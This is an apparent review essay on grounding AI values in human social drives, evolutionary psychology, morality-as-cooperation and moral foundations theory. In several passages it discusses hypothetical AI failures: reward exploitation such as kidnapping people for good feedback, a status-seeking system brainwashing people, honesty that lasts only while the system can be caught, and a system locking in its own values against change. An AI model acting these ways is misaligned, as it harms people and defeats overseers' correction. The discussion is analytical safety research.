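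Byrnes proposes that the brain detects other people's feelings through overlap between concepts. Over the years, a Thought Assessor learns to send a cringe signal when one's own stomach is punched. The pattern for "his stomach is getting punched" shares some neurons with the pattern for "my stomach is getting punched", so watching someone else get punched sends a weaker cringe signal down the same line. Byrnes calls this fast, involuntary response a transient empathetic simulation, and it need not involve sympathy. It gives the Steering Subsystem a readable sign that someone else is feeling something, and innate circuits can then react kindly or cruelly.

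An obvious difficulty is that someone who watches a punch has not been hit, so ordinary error correction should teach the assessor to stop predicting a cringe, and the signal would fade. The preprint *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) combines visual detectors in the superior colliculus and supervised learning in the amygdala with brainstem control of attention and learning rate. Slower learning while someone attends to another person would protect the signal. The solution is ingenious, but it relies heavily on several parts working together.

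### From approval to pride, norms and status

Byrnes sorts four of the resulting drives by whether your brain treats the other person as a friend or an enemy, and by whether that person is thinking about you.

| | The other person feels something | The other person feels something about me |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: their pleasure feels good and their distress feels bad | Approval Reward: their liking feels good and their disapproval feels bad |
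| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: their distress feels good | Provocation Reward: annoying them feels good |

*Social drives 2* (2025) applies Approval Reward to everyday life. A simplified version of Byrnes's description is r = f·a·v, where r is the reward, v is the other person's feeling about me, a is how strongly my body responds to that person (racing heart, sweaty palms), and f runs from +1 for a close friend to −1 for an enemy. Byrnes observes that thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds. Suppose a girl wears baggy jeans and a seventeen-year-old she admires is pleased (f = 0.9, a = 0.8, v = 1). The reward is 0.72. An equally pleased teacher, with f = 0.5 and a = 0.1, gives a reward of only 0.05. The numbers are invented, but with a reward about fourteen times larger, she will adopt the seventeen-year-old's taste in clothes over the teacher's.

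So far she has learned to follow a norm. Approval also makes her want to get credit for good deeds and avoid blame for bad ones. This can be a desire to help, but it can also lead to lying and flattery. She also finds it rewarding to be someone people are generally glad to see, and pursuing that amounts to seeking status.

Pride also depends on the circuit responding to thoughts as well as sights. The girl gets a faint reward just from imagining the older girl's reaction, so she can feel proud of her jeans when she is alone. People can get this kind of reward easily and at any time, and Byrnes guesses that they may do so ten thousand times a day, mostly without noticing. Similarly, she may keep a promise that nobody could catch her breaking, much as someone sitting on a sealed box with a spider inside stays nervous despite knowing that the spider can't get out.

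Byrnes applies the same idea to how people see their own desires. Imagine a man who likes both reading in bed and walking alone. If his friends admire walkers, he will think of walking as what he really wants and of reading as a lapse, and if they admire readers, he will think the reverse. If Byrnes is right, the desires a person endorses partly reflect what the people around her admire. This complicates value learning, which needs a normative assumption to separate a person's values from her weaknesses, because a natural choice is to count the desires she endorses as her values.

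Punishing other people's lapses is harder to explain. A reader commented on the post that approval can sustain punishment once everyone knows what punishment signals, but can't get it started. Byrnes replied that the anger starts with conflicting wants. If Alice wants pizza and Beth wants sushi, Beth is making Alice's evening worse, so Alice begins to treat her as an enemy and gets angry. Everyone learns from such quarrels that anger at an act shows a dislike of it. A girl can then show her friends how much she values honesty by getting angry at liars. Byrnes admits that he hasn't worked out how someone comes to treat a friend as an enemy.

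Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes a simpler rival theory, in which people have psychological machinery dedicated to learning norms, following them and punishing violators. This would directly explain why people punish harmless breaches such as dressing badly. But it would also need innate circuits that can recognise a norm, and Byrnes doubts that the genome could build them.

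Byrnes also doubts that status is an innate goal, though many people in his circles hold that humans are always pursuing prestige, even when they don't realise it. He thinks status is too abstract, because nothing in the Steering Subsystem could pick it out from everything else a person has learned. A circuit could pick out a friend feeling pleased while thinking about you, and seeking status is one of several habits that grow from rewarding that. This account also fits the fact that people sometimes stand by a principle when everyone will scorn them for it, or care what a cartoon hero would think of them.

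*Social drives 2* calls this a minor dispute, since both theories predict more or less the same human behaviour. But the difference could be enormous for a powerful AI system. A system that wanted status for its own sake would have a reason to brainwash people into adoring it, whereas one that took pride in being honest might not.

### How much the genome can specify

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope used a similar argument in developing shard theory, an account of how reinforcement forms values. In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), Turner points out how hard it is to scan a trained neural network and find its concept of a tree. A person's concept of death likewise forms somewhere that no gene could specify in advance, so no gene can connect that concept directly to fear. In *The shard theory of human values* (2022), Pope and Turner suggest that the genome supplies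 only simple rewards, such as one for sugar. When a baby drinks juice, the reward strengthens whatever thoughts and movements led to the drink. This creates a "shard", a learned influence that pushes the child towards juice in situations similar to those where juice was rewarding before. In this theory, adult values are large collections of shards.

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller replied in *The heritability of human values* (2022) with evidence from twin and adoption studies. These studies find that genetic differences account for a substantial part of the variation in political attitudes, religiosity and many other values, while growing up in the same home often accounts for much less than people expect. If childhood reinforcement created values, children with the same parents, school and church should resemble each other more than they do.

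Miller's evidence counts strongly against the view that upbringing explains most of the differences between people. It counts less against the claim that genes can't specify detailed values, because genes can make values heritable just by affecting how strong each drive is. Byrnes, who accepts the twin findings, gives this explanation in a discussion under *Social drives 2*. People try out many ways of living, including ones that don't suit them, and keep those that feel good. If two brothers receive the same praise, the one who responds to it more strongly learns more from it. Over the years their values diverge, while twins who share their drive strengths develop similar values.

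This explanation is hard to test because a theorist can always add another drive to account for another heritable value. It would count against the explanation if identical twins agreed on narrow questions much more than their general temperaments could explain. Miller's evidence gives designers a reason to let θ vary from person to person.

### Giving an AI the same drives

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes considers a hypothetical AI system that learns as he thinks the brain does, by reinforcement and with a continually updated model of the world. Its programmers choose the reward function, and he would have them include versions of Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward but leave out the two rewards that concern enemies.

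Sympathy would not be enough. A powerful system that cared only about how people feel might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. Byrnes counts on Approval Reward to restrain it, through pride, respect for what people want and attachment to social norms. That requires three ingredients:

- The system needs concepts of human emotions that the reward code can read. Researchers might let it watch a great deal of video, then search its network for those concepts and label them. Byrnes leans towards this option. It would give programmers an access to learned concepts that, on Turner's argument, the genome never had.
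- The system has to apply those concepts to the people it meets. Detectors for faces and speech could direct its attention, as innate ones seem to do in babies.
- Its thoughts about people have to trigger the rewards. Video could be enough for sympathy, but for approval the system must deal with real people who can judge it.

Byrnes notes that programmers could choose whose approval an AI system wants, whereas parents can't choose whom their teenagers admire. But the system may learn to make a good impression on the chosen person, because seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest. Byrnes would rather begin with a non-social drive. A system that hates confusion and loves working things out might come to admire clear thinkers, and then take pride in being clear and truthful itself. He calls the result a truth-seeking disagreeable nerd, and although this is his favourite plan, he expects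 it to fail.

Byrnes's biggest worry about pride is that it may depend on a slight risk of getting caught. That risk never fully disappears among people of roughly equal power, but a vastly more powerful system could be certain that nobody would find out. He argues against this worry at length. After careful introspection, he believes his own honesty doesn't come from fear of exposure, since he will happily annoy people by disagreeing with them in public. He concludes that some motives of this kind would survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if they form in the right way. This is an important claim, and one person's introspection is weak evidence for it.

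The drives would also leave the system's values open to change, which creates what Byrnes calls the value drift dilemma. If designers don't lock in any present values, such as the badness of torture, they can't predict what the system will want once technology and its own understanding have changed radically. If they do lock some in, they rule out moral progress and make the system brittle, because fixed rules rely on concepts that may no longer fit the world. The training signal has a similar problem. If designers keep updating the system from labelled examples of good and bad, they will eventually reach situations where the labels no longer match what the designers meant. If they stop updating it, what it has already learned gradually loses its original meaning.

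Byrnes finds both sides of both dilemmas unacceptable, but has decided this can't be a decisive objection because human societies face the same dilemmas. If he had to choose, he would mostly leave values open and keep updating. He hopes a system with enough foresight would protect the values that matter to it.

A soft prior is usually the safe compromise between a hard constraint and no constraint, but it is less reassuring when the values at stake are the system's own. New data move a learner's estimate of what someone values towards an answer that exists independently of the learner, but there may be no such answer to correct a system's own values when they drift. If the system deliberately protects its values from further change, they become fixed after all, at a time the system chooses, so it matters a great deal what they are by then.

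*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that an AI's restraints need not resemble human drives, as long as they produce safe behaviour in the dangerous situations the system actually meets.

### Spite and domination

The same innate machinery that makes people kind also makes them enjoy an enemy's misery. In the formula above, a negative f turns sympathy into schadenfreude. Byrnes proposes keeping f positive at all times, so that the system never treats anyone as an enemy. He thinks sympathy for the victims and some planning would still be enough for it to deal with bullies. A more awkward problem is that the system may need to have an emotion to simulate it in others. A system that had never felt spite might misread spiteful people, so Byrnes allows that a little spite may be necessary, perhaps only during training.

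*Social status part 2/2* suggests that people also have a drive to feel feared, much stronger in some than in others. Byrnes assigns this drive to a different circuit, so fixing f would not affect it, but a designer could leave it out. The system might still dominate people as a means to something else. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* warns that a system may fit its reward function so closely that it exploits the function's errors, for example by kidnapping people to make them give it good feedback. A system that wants approval could do that without wanting power.

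Leaving out spite is easy to defend, but other omissions will be more controversial. Byrnes is inclined to tune the detectors to people and not to animals, so that animals do well to the extent that people want them to. Many vegetarians would object, and under his plan whether the AI cares about animals directly could depend on the settings of a classifier. A designer can use the theory of innate drives to identify the possible settings, but needs some other basis for judging which are right.

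None of this applies to a system meant to understand people. Its model of them must include spite. Otherwise, when a man pays to ruin his rival, the system will infer that he wanted something else the money bought.

### What could test the theory

Much of the foundation is ordinary neuroscience. In experiments on rodents, researchers have found small groups of neurons in the hypothalamus that control hunger and others that control social behaviour. Reward-based learning in the striatum is also well established. The claim that the whole cortex starts without content is more controversial, and psychologists who think infants are born with knowledge of objects and other minds would reject it.

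The social circuit is a hypothesis. Byrnes writes that the neurons that would represent friend and enemy are, to his knowledge, "not yet known to science". He has revised his views quickly. The 2022 series included a separate drive to feel liked or admired, which he later absorbed into Approval Reward. In June 2026 he added a notice to *Valence & Liking / Admiring* telling readers not to bother with most of it. These revisions are to his credit, but a designer who had built the earlier version into an AI would now have the wrong reward function.

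His guess about friend and enemy is specific enough to test in animals. He expects two groups of cells that inhibit each other, by analogy with hunger and fullness. If experimenters found these cells in mice and activated the enemy group, a mouse that normally avoids a cage-mate's distress should begin to find it rewarding. If no manipulation could reverse sympathy and approval together, the table of four rewards would look more like a way of classifying behavior than a description of a circuit.

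Byrnes thinks that bodily arousal multiplies the social rewards but not hunger, and he uses this to explain why people whose bodies respond weakly can become sociopaths with normal appetites. One could test this by giving volunteers a drug that dampens arousal. If he is right, they should work less hard for praise from someone they admire, but just as hard as before for a sandwich.

Simulation would come closest to the engineering question. Researchers could train one group of artificial agents that learn their own model of the world and have a fixed reward code that responds only to crude detectors and a few learned predictors. A second group would be rewarded directly for rank. If Byrnes is right, agents in the first group should develop norms, punish violations and follow the norms even when nobody is watching. Researchers would then make one agent in each group too powerful for the others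 to catch or punish. The theories that Byrnes regards as nearly equivalent in people predict different behaviour in this case. The agent rewarded for rank would have a strong incentive to cheat, while the one rewarded for approval should, at least for a while, keep behaving as if the others could see it.

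## Evolved cooperation as the source of shared moral rules

Byrnes's theory does not specify which values a person's drives will produce. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, starts from the values that nearly all people share and defines them as what a value learner should look for. The essay argues that evolutionary psychology, which traces behaviour to the advantages it gave our ancestors, can explain both why people value what they do and when their values mislead them. For example, a love of sugar and fat served Stone Age hunter-gatherers well but leads to diabetes in people who have supermarkets.

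This definition is an alternative to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. Under CEV, an AI would predict what better-informed and wiser versions of people would want, and act on the wishes that converge. Nobody knows whether people's wishes would converge, or on what. Evolved values, by contrast, already exist, so scientists can study them. Some, such as wanting all the money in the town's bank vaults, serve a person's own interests and those of her relatives. Others, such as accepting that most of that money belongs to other people, are compromises that let people live together.

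The author admits that much of evolutionary psychology consists of plausible but untested stories, and that researchers and their AI systems would have to more or less finish the field to complete the proposal. For now, the proposal gives a learner a target but very little information about what the target contains.

### An ordering with gaps

The essay's main technical claim is that shared moral intuitions are weaker than a reward function. A reward function ranks every outcome against every other, while the intuitions rank only some pairs, which mathematicians call a partial ordering. Consider four possible futures:

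- A: a fair society that gives individuals a lot of freedom
- B: a fair society that puts the cohesion of the group first
- C: the same society as A, except that the strong rob the weak
- D: no people left alive

Almost everyone would rank A above C, and would rank A, B and C above D. People disagree about A and B because they weigh freedom and cohesion differently. B and C arguably have no agreed ranking either, since someone who hates conformity might put up with robbers to escape it. That leaves agreement on four of the six pairs.

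A reward function R is compatible with the intuitions if R(x) > R(y) whenever they rank x above y. Of the 24 possible orderings of the four outcomes, only three are compatible: ABCD, ACBD and BACD. The intuitions exclude every ordering that puts human extinction first, as a machine whose only goal was making paperclips might. Infinitely many reward functions fit each of the three compatible orderings, because the gaps between outcomes can be any size.

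In the weighted-sum model, ranking x above y means that Σ w_k(φ_k(x) − φ_k(y)) > 0. Each such pair excludes half of all possible value profiles, and a person's own choices can then narrow down the rest. A single pair that ranks a fair society above extinction also rules out the sign-reversed reward function that Armstrong and Mindermann described, which would rank extinction higher. But a designer can assume that people prefer to avoid extinction without relying on biology.

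The paper describes the intuitions as fuzzy, with borderline reward functions that some people would accept and others wouldn't. This suggests treating the intuitions as a soft prior for most pairs and as hard constraints only for the clearest ones.

An ordering of outcomes also gives a system too little information about risk. Suppose one reward function gives A, B, C and D the values 10, 9, 8 and 0, and another gives them 10, 9, 8 and −10,000. Both produce the order ABCD. If a system can turn C into A at a 1% risk of D, the expected reward under the first function is 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 0 = 9.9. This is more than the 8 it gets by keeping C, so the system takes the gamble. Under the second function, the expected reward is 9.9 − 100 = −90.1, so the system keeps C.

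The proposed solution is to make survival a hard constraint that comes before flourishing, and to avoid irreversible choices. This gives the sensible answer in this example. Taken literally, though, the constraint would forbid anything that raised the risk of extinction by one in a trillion, which almost any large project might do, so someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

### Tribes and politics

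A reader of the essay objected that evolved values include loyalty to "my tribe", ambition and a taste for dominance. The reader argued that concern for all of humanity developed late and is unusual, so anyone who looks to evolution for values should expect to find tribalism. The author agreed that this was true on the savannah, but replied that in a world of eight billion people and nuclear-armed alliances, it seems intelligent to count the whole species and its pets as the tribe. The reader pointed out that technologically advanced tribalists are destroying each other right now.

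The reader has the stronger argument in this exchange. The essay derives concern for everyone from a sense of fairness that evolved between members of a group, and then enlarges the group. But it justifies enlarging the group by what is prudent today, not by what people evolved to feel. The author replies that the willingness to overrule one's instincts also evolved. That may be true, but if both tribal loyalty and the willingness to overrule it evolved, the definition needs a rule for choosing between them.

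The essay gives a partial rule that when an evolved value does serious harm in the modern environment and there is no easy fix, the AI should discuss with people what they would want if they were wiser and better informed. Another reader said this made the proposal look like a continuation of CEV, and the author conceded that calling it an "alternative" was an oversimplification.

The first reader also argued that people split more evenly on political values, which one person can't satisfy without affecting others. The author replied that the definition covers only what the great majority share and leaves the rest unranked. Some disagreements might come from a shared rule. If people who grow up in danger consistently care more about cohesion, the tendency could be an adaptation, and a learner could make its prior depend on a person's upbringing. The author has not said what should happen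 if 2–4% of people have genes that give them different values.

Leaving competing values unranked is a reasonable way to describe human disagreement, but an AI often has to act anyway. An AI that helps a government set taxes must favour some balance between freedom and cohesion. Shared moral intuitions would stop it from recommending mass murder, but the tax rate would have to come from another source, such as an election.

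### Seven kinds of cooperation

The essay mentions fairness, honesty and a liking for flowers and parks, but it gives no complete list of evolved values. The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry offers a much more definite list. His theory, morality-as-cooperation, holds that morality is a collection of biological and cultural solutions to the recurring problems of living together. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse derive seven moral rules from game theory and kin selection theory, and look for them in written accounts of 60 societies.

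| Problem | Behaviour that people should consider good | Societies where they found it praised (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Allocating resources to relatives | Helping family | 47 |
| Coordinating for mutual benefit | Helping one's group | 44 |
| Exchanging favours without being cheated | Returning favours, and taking revenge for injuries | 43 |
| Settling a contest by showing strength | Being brave | 32 |
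| Settling a contest by giving way | Respecting superiors | 35 |
| Dividing a disputed resource | Compromising and sharing fairly | 9 |
| Deciding who keeps a resource | Respecting others' property | 54 |

Helping family follows from the biologist W. D. Hamilton's theory of kin selection. Genes for helping a relative can spread if rb > c, where r is how closely the two are related, b is the benefit to the relative and c is the loss to the helper. For full sisters r is one half, so the benefit must be more than twice the loss.

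Returning favours solves a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the giver of a favour loses 1 and the receiver gains 3. A neighbour begins by doing favours but stops as soon as she gets none back. Someone who always returns them gains 2 each round, while someone who never does gains 3 once and then nothing. If the chance of another round is always δ, there will be 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average. Returning favours therefore yields more when 2/(1 − δ) > 3, which is when δ is more than one third. Friendship is easier to sustain with a neighbour than with a passing stranger because neighbours are more likely to meet again.

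Respect for property can emerge in a similar way. For example, two equally strong animals might want a nest worth 4, and the loser of a fight would lose 10. If both fight, each can expect (4 − 10)/2 = −3. If both follow the rule that whoever holds the nest keeps it, and each is the holder half the time, they average 2. Once the rule is common, an animal that always fights does worse than one that follows the rule, because it gets 4 when it is the holder and −3 when it isn't, for an average of only 0.5.

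These games show why certain behaviour could become common, but not that it is innate. Their solutions also do not always match what people would call right. In the bargaining game behind fairness, the solution divides the resource in proportion to each side's power, so the shares are equal only when the sides are equally powerful. A learner that took its idea of fairness from this game would favour a landlord over a tenant who has nowhere else to live.

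### Testing the list on 60 societies, then 256

Curry and colleagues chose a sample of 60 societies from the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of ethnographies. The sample was designed to represent all the main regions of the world. For each society, the archive had at least 1,200 pages, and an ethnographer who knew the language had lived there for more than a year. A search of this material produced 3,460 paragraphs about morality from 603 sources. Two of the researchers coded every paragraph, and a third coder who did not know the hypothesis coded the 1,426 that the first two considered relevant.

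The final set had 962 observed moral judgements of the seven behaviours, and 961 were positive. The exception was an account of the Chuuk, in Micronesia, who admired open theft because it showed that the thief was not afraid of anyone. In seven other paragraphs, the Chuuk approved of respecting property. On average, Curry and colleagues found 4.4 of the seven rules in each society, and the frequency of the rules did not differ significantly between regions.

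The coding method helps explain why the result was as high as 961 out of 962. Coders counted the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval. Before they discussed their differences, their agreement was moderate overall, with a kappa of 0.58 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Kappa was 0.75 for property but only 0.14 for fairness, because the third coder counted sharing in general as fairness. However, the coders disagreed only about whether a paragraph showed approval or disapproval at all, never about which of the two it showed.

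A rule's absence from a society's records is only weak evidence that the society lacked it. Societies with more paragraphs in the archive tended to show more of the seven rules, so some rules probably went unrecorded. Fairness may also be rare in the table because the coders counted only cases where dividing something settled or prevented a dispute.

Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the study to 256 societies. They wrote a dictionary of words associated with each of the seven rules and had a computer count them in the archive's accounts of another 196 societies. They again found most of the rules in most societies and in every region, with small differences by region and by how people got their food. They also checked the computer's results against the earlier hand-coding. The larger sample makes it less likely that the first 60 societies were unusual. But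 both studies used the same archive, so any habits ethnographers share would affect both, and counting words can register a complaint about property as respect for it.

For a value learner, these findings support the choice of dimensions and the sign of each weight. They provide almost no information about the size of the weights, because Curry and colleagues recorded only whether a rule was present, though they had the impression that some societies put family before group and others did the reverse. Even good estimates of the weights might not predict behavior well. *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior* finds that moral values, as measured under this theory and its main rival in moral psychology, poorly predict what people do in everyday life. If so, an assistant would learn little about someone's moral values by watching her behave.

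No AI system appears to have used the seven rules as its value dimensions. The dictionary comes closest to a usable tool, since it could score a chatbot's answers for how often they mention family or property. Using that score as a reward would be a mistake, because a system could raise it simply by mentioning family more often.

The list may also be too short. In a comment published with Curry and colleagues' study, the psychologist Paul Bloom argues that people everywhere also moralise about sex and the treatment of the dead, which have no obvious connection to cooperation. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* criticises the theory for neglecting disgust. Curry and colleagues concede that they have not yet explained sexual morality and some kinds of purity.

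Bloom was also unsure what could prove the theory wrong. If people condemn one of the seven behaviours, Curry and colleagues can say that it conflicted with some larger form of cooperation, as when thieves loyally help each other rob a bank. They could make the theory easier to test by predicting which rule people would put first in each conflict.

### What babies prefer

Bloom points out that Curry's theory does not specify which parts of morality are innate and which are learned. Studies of babies offer some evidence, since a baby has had little time to learn moral rules. *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom, 2007) reports the best-known experiment. Babies watched a wooden shape with eyes try to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. When offered both characters, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper.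 Babies showed no such preference when the object on the hill was lifeless, which suggested they were judging how one character treated another.

Later attempts to repeat the result had mixed success, so 37 laboratories on five continents ran the experiment together. In *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025), Lucca, Yuen and colleagues report results from 567 of the 1,018 babies they tested. Those 567 were aged between five and a half and ten and a half months. Of those who saw the climber, 49.3% chose the helper. Of those who saw a lifeless object pushed up or down, 55.9% chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance.

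The new study is far larger than the original and used an analysis fixed in advance, so it deserves much more weight. Babies might still favour helpers in a different task or at a later age, and a trait that develops late can still be innate, as beards are. But a designer can no longer cite the hill experiment as good evidence that people are born preferring those who help. The failed replication matters less for a system that serves adults, who generally approve of helping however they came to do so.

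### When a value's origin counts against it

The evolutionary origin of a value gives a learner a reason to expect it, but some philosophers treat the same origin as a reason to distrust the value. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) illustrates this with an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. In an evolutionary debunking argument, natural selection is like the pill, because it shaped people's values according to what helped their ancestors reproduce, regardless of what is right.

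Some of these arguments target particular values, such as the desire for retribution or the preference for one's own species, while others target all of morality. Philosophers disagree sharply about whether any of them work, and a common objection is that they would also discredit too many other beliefs. Dale and Saad think the arguments matter to AI even if they are unsound, because they can still reduce people's confidence in a value or lead an AI system to change its own values.

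The problem with the evolutionary proposal is that an AI can do exactly what its designers asked and still inherit their mistake. If favouring one's own group is an error that evolution built into people, an AI told to learn evolved values would find that error almost everywhere. Helping the group is on Curry's list, and his examples include siding with it in a dispute. More data would make the AI's estimate of this value more accurate but would give no evidence that the value was wrong.

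One could reply that there is no independent moral truth for evolved values to miss, since the essay's proposal deliberately sets such truths aside. Dale and Saad doubt that this is a complete defence. If what is right depends only on what people would accept after careful, fully informed reflection, facts about evolution can still count against a belief by the believer's own standards. An example is a woman who believes that wasting food is always wrong, but would give up the belief if she learned how evolution had produced it. The essay also gives reflection a role, but mainly for values that have become maladaptive. Retribution might still be adaptive even if people would reject it after learning how it evolved.

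The two approaches differ most clearly over whether AI systems themselves could matter morally. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* compares an aligned AI to a beaver's dam, a tool that evolution leads its makers to build for their own benefit. It argues that people who give such an AI moral weight are applying instincts that evolved for dealing with living partners, which it calls a "maladaptive category error". One reader replied that a sentient being's suffering matters unconditionally, and suggested storing such systems safely until society can treat them properly. Dale and Saad consider the opposite bias, arguing that if people dismiss digital minds only because their ancestors had no such partners to cooperate with, that origin doesn't support the dismissal. Evolutionary psychology could explain both reactions, but it can't establish whether reproductive advantage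 is the right standard for judging them.

Dale and Saad don't think inverse reinforcement learning solves the problem by itself. A system might learn people's values correctly and then abandon them after coming across a debunking argument. Training it on examples of good reasoning about such arguments would be hard, because experts disagree. Dale and Saad would rather have a system change its values too little than too much, provided people can correct it later, because a powerful system that wrongly gave up a value could cause a catastrophe.

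Dale and Saad suggest a parliament of AI systems with different moral outlooks, which can act only when most or all of them agree. They propose testing it by giving the members fabricated evidence that the belief that premature death is bad was produced by evolution and has no connection to moral truth. The members would then vote on whether to kill a person, whom they wrongly believe to be real, in exchange for a small increase in their budget. If the rules require unanimity, the parliament passes the test as long as one member votes against the killing. The design assumes that doing nothing is usually safe, which Dale and Saad acknowledge is a poor assumption on a motorway.

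## Moral foundations

Curry started from game theory and predicted which behaviour people would praise, whereas Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph started from what people already moralise about. In 2004 they searched anthropology, cultural psychology and evolutionary psychology for moral concerns found in many societies, and picked out five that evolution could plausibly have prepared people to have. With Jesse Graham and others, they developed the list into moral foundations theory, according to which the five concerns are innate and each culture builds its own morality on them. In *Moral Foundations Theory* (2013), Graham, Haidt and colleagues call themselves "unabashed pluralists", meaning that they don't think any single principle lies behind all moral judgement.

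| Foundation | Problem it may have helped our ancestors solve | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Protecting vulnerable children | Laughing at an amputee on a train |
| Fairness | Trading favours without losing out to cheats | Copying in an exam |
| Loyalty | Holding a coalition together | Running down one's own team to its rivals |
| Authority | Getting on in a hierarchy | Talking over a teacher |
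| Sanctity, or purity | Avoiding disease | Eating a dead pet |

In moral foundations theory, a newborn's moral mind is like the first draft of a book, which a culture then edits. A readiness to feel disgust at contamination might become a ban on pork in one society and a horror of food additives in another. In the weighted-sum model, the theory supplies the dimensions φ and upbringing strongly influences the weights w. But upbringing also affects what counts as a breach, so a designer can't give eating pork a sanctity score without knowing how the person eating it was raised.

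Graham and colleagues proposed five criteria for adding a foundation to the list:

- People condemn breaches even when they aren't the victims.
- The reaction is quick and emotional.
- The concern is widespread across cultures.
- There is evidence of innate preparation, such as signs of the concern in other primates or in infants.
- An evolutionary model explains how the concern helped our ancestors.

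Only the studies of primates and infants provide direct evidence about whether moral foundations are innate, and the infant evidence is weaker now that 37 laboratories have failed to reproduce babies' preference for characters who help others. A rule that every society invented independently could meet most of the other criteria without being innate, if it had a plausible evolutionary explanation.

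### A list that keeps changing

In *The Righteous Mind* (2012), Haidt added liberty, the concern that makes people resent bullies and tyrants. Libertarians had been hard to fit into the original scheme because they had moral convictions but cared little about many of the concerns on the list. *Morality beyond the WEIRD* (2023), by Mohammad Atari, Haidt, Graham and colleagues, split fairness into equality, the intuition that everyone should get the same treatment and outcome, and proportionality, the intuition that rewards should match contributions. Its new six-foundation questionnaire does not include liberty.

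Haidt and his colleagues offered the original five foundations as the best-supported candidates, so revisions to the list are less of a problem for psychologists than for a programmer who has to choose reward dimensions. Suppose a manager has to split a £1,000 bonus between two colleagues, one of whom did 70% of the work. An even split scores 1 for equality and 0 for proportionality, and a 70:30 split scores the reverse. With two dimensions, the difference in reward between the splits is w_equality − w_proportionality, so the learner can infer from her choice which she cares about more. If the programmer uses a single fairness dimension that averages the two, both splits score 0.5, and the learner can't infer anything about fairness from her choice.

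The learner still has to infer why she keeps choosing the even split. If the colleague who did less usually has a sick child at home, the learner may attribute her choices to care. It would then predict that she would give that colleague more than half, a division she might find outrageous.

A soft prior avoids most of this damage. The programmer can keep equality and proportionality as separate dimensions and assume that their weights are strongly correlated, for example at 0.9. The learner then starts out treating them as nearly the same but will separate them after enough data on bonuses, which it could never do with a single dimension.

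### How well the questionnaire travels

If the moral foundations are distinct, people's answers to two questions about loyalty should correlate more strongly than their answers to one about loyalty and one about care. In 2019, Doğruyol, Alper and Yılmaz tested a short form of the original 30-item Moral Foundations Questionnaire in 30 societies. They found that the five-factor structure held in both Western and non-Western societies, although how strongly particular items were linked to their factors varied. This is decent support for using the same φ everywhere, but the variation makes it risky to compare countries' average scores.

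Relations between the foundations generalise less well across groups. Researchers often group care and fairness as individualising foundations, which protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity as binding foundations, which hold groups together. According to UK Values' *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community*, progressives prioritise care and especially equality, conservatives rate all six revised foundations as important and score much higher on the binding ones, and both value proportionality. A learner could use this pattern to guess from a person's politics how much weight they give each foundation. But Davis and colleagues reported in 2016 that the link between binding foundations and conservatism was weaker among Black Americans than among white Americans, so these guesses would be less reliable for Black Americans.

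Atari and colleagues developed the revised questionnaire with 3,360 people in five populations, tested it on 3,902 people in 19 populations, and compared it with the original in a further study of 1,410 people in three populations. The revised version was reliable across cultures and predicted other measures better than the original. They also found that cultures differ in how the foundations relate to one another and in which ones are most central. This suggests that a designer should let Σ, the table of how weights vary together, differ between populations even if φ stays the same.

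The project covered 25 populations, which is broad for a psychology study, but PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024) quotes the researchers' caution that participants were "educated enough to complete the surveys online". The people this excludes may well be the ones whose moral concerns differ most from those of the psychologists who wrote the survey items.

Twin studies have produced conflicting results on whether the moral foundations are heritable. Smith, Alford and colleagues (2016), in *Intuitive Ethics and Political Orientations*, found little evidence that they are, and people's scores changed a good deal over time. Zakharin and Bates (2022), in *Testing heritability of moral foundations*, combined two twin samples totalling 2,020 people and estimated heritability at 49% for the individualising group and 66% for the binding group. They also found genetic influences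 specific to care, fairness and purity, but not to loyalty or authority.

Measurement error could explain part of the gap. If half the variation in a questionnaire score is noise, a trait that is 60% heritable will appear to be 30% heritable. Zakharin and Bates removed much of this noise by estimating the heritability of the factors behind people's answers. But heritability estimates concern differences between people, so their result doesn't settle whether the foundations are innate.

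### Whether it all comes down to harm

In *The Theory of Dyadic Morality* (2018), Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray argue that people condemn an act to the extent that they see someone intentionally harming a vulnerable victim. They reject the idea of a list of separate moral foundations. In their view, someone who objects to blasphemy or pornography also sees a victim, perhaps a child, a soul or society. In earlier experiments, Gray, Schein and Ward found that people perceived victims even in acts designed to be harmless. Gray and Keeney argued in 2015 that the purity stories used in moral foundations research tend to be stranger than the harm stories, so people may be reacting to the strangeness.

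Haidt's side can cite moral dumbfounding as evidence. When he told people about adult siblings who secretly slept together once, with no ill effects, many still called it wrong after they ran out of reasons. If harm were the whole basis of their judgement, removing the harm should have changed it. Royzman and colleagues objected in 2015 that many participants don't believe the story is harmless. Haidt's side can also reply that the harm theory risks becoming impossible to refute, because if damage to a soul counts as harm, almost any objection can be redescribed as a concern about harm.

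In moral foundations theory, people share the same moral dimensions but weight them differently. In the harm theory, people disagree mainly because they see different victims, which can be written roughly as R_i(x) = −w_i h_i(x), where h_i is the harm that person i perceives. If a woman objects to flag burning, an assistant that uses the foundations would raise its estimate of how much she values loyalty and expect her to stand by her country in other disputes. An assistant that uses the harm theory would conclude that she thinks flag burning hurts veterans, and would expect her to object less if veterans told her they didn't mind.

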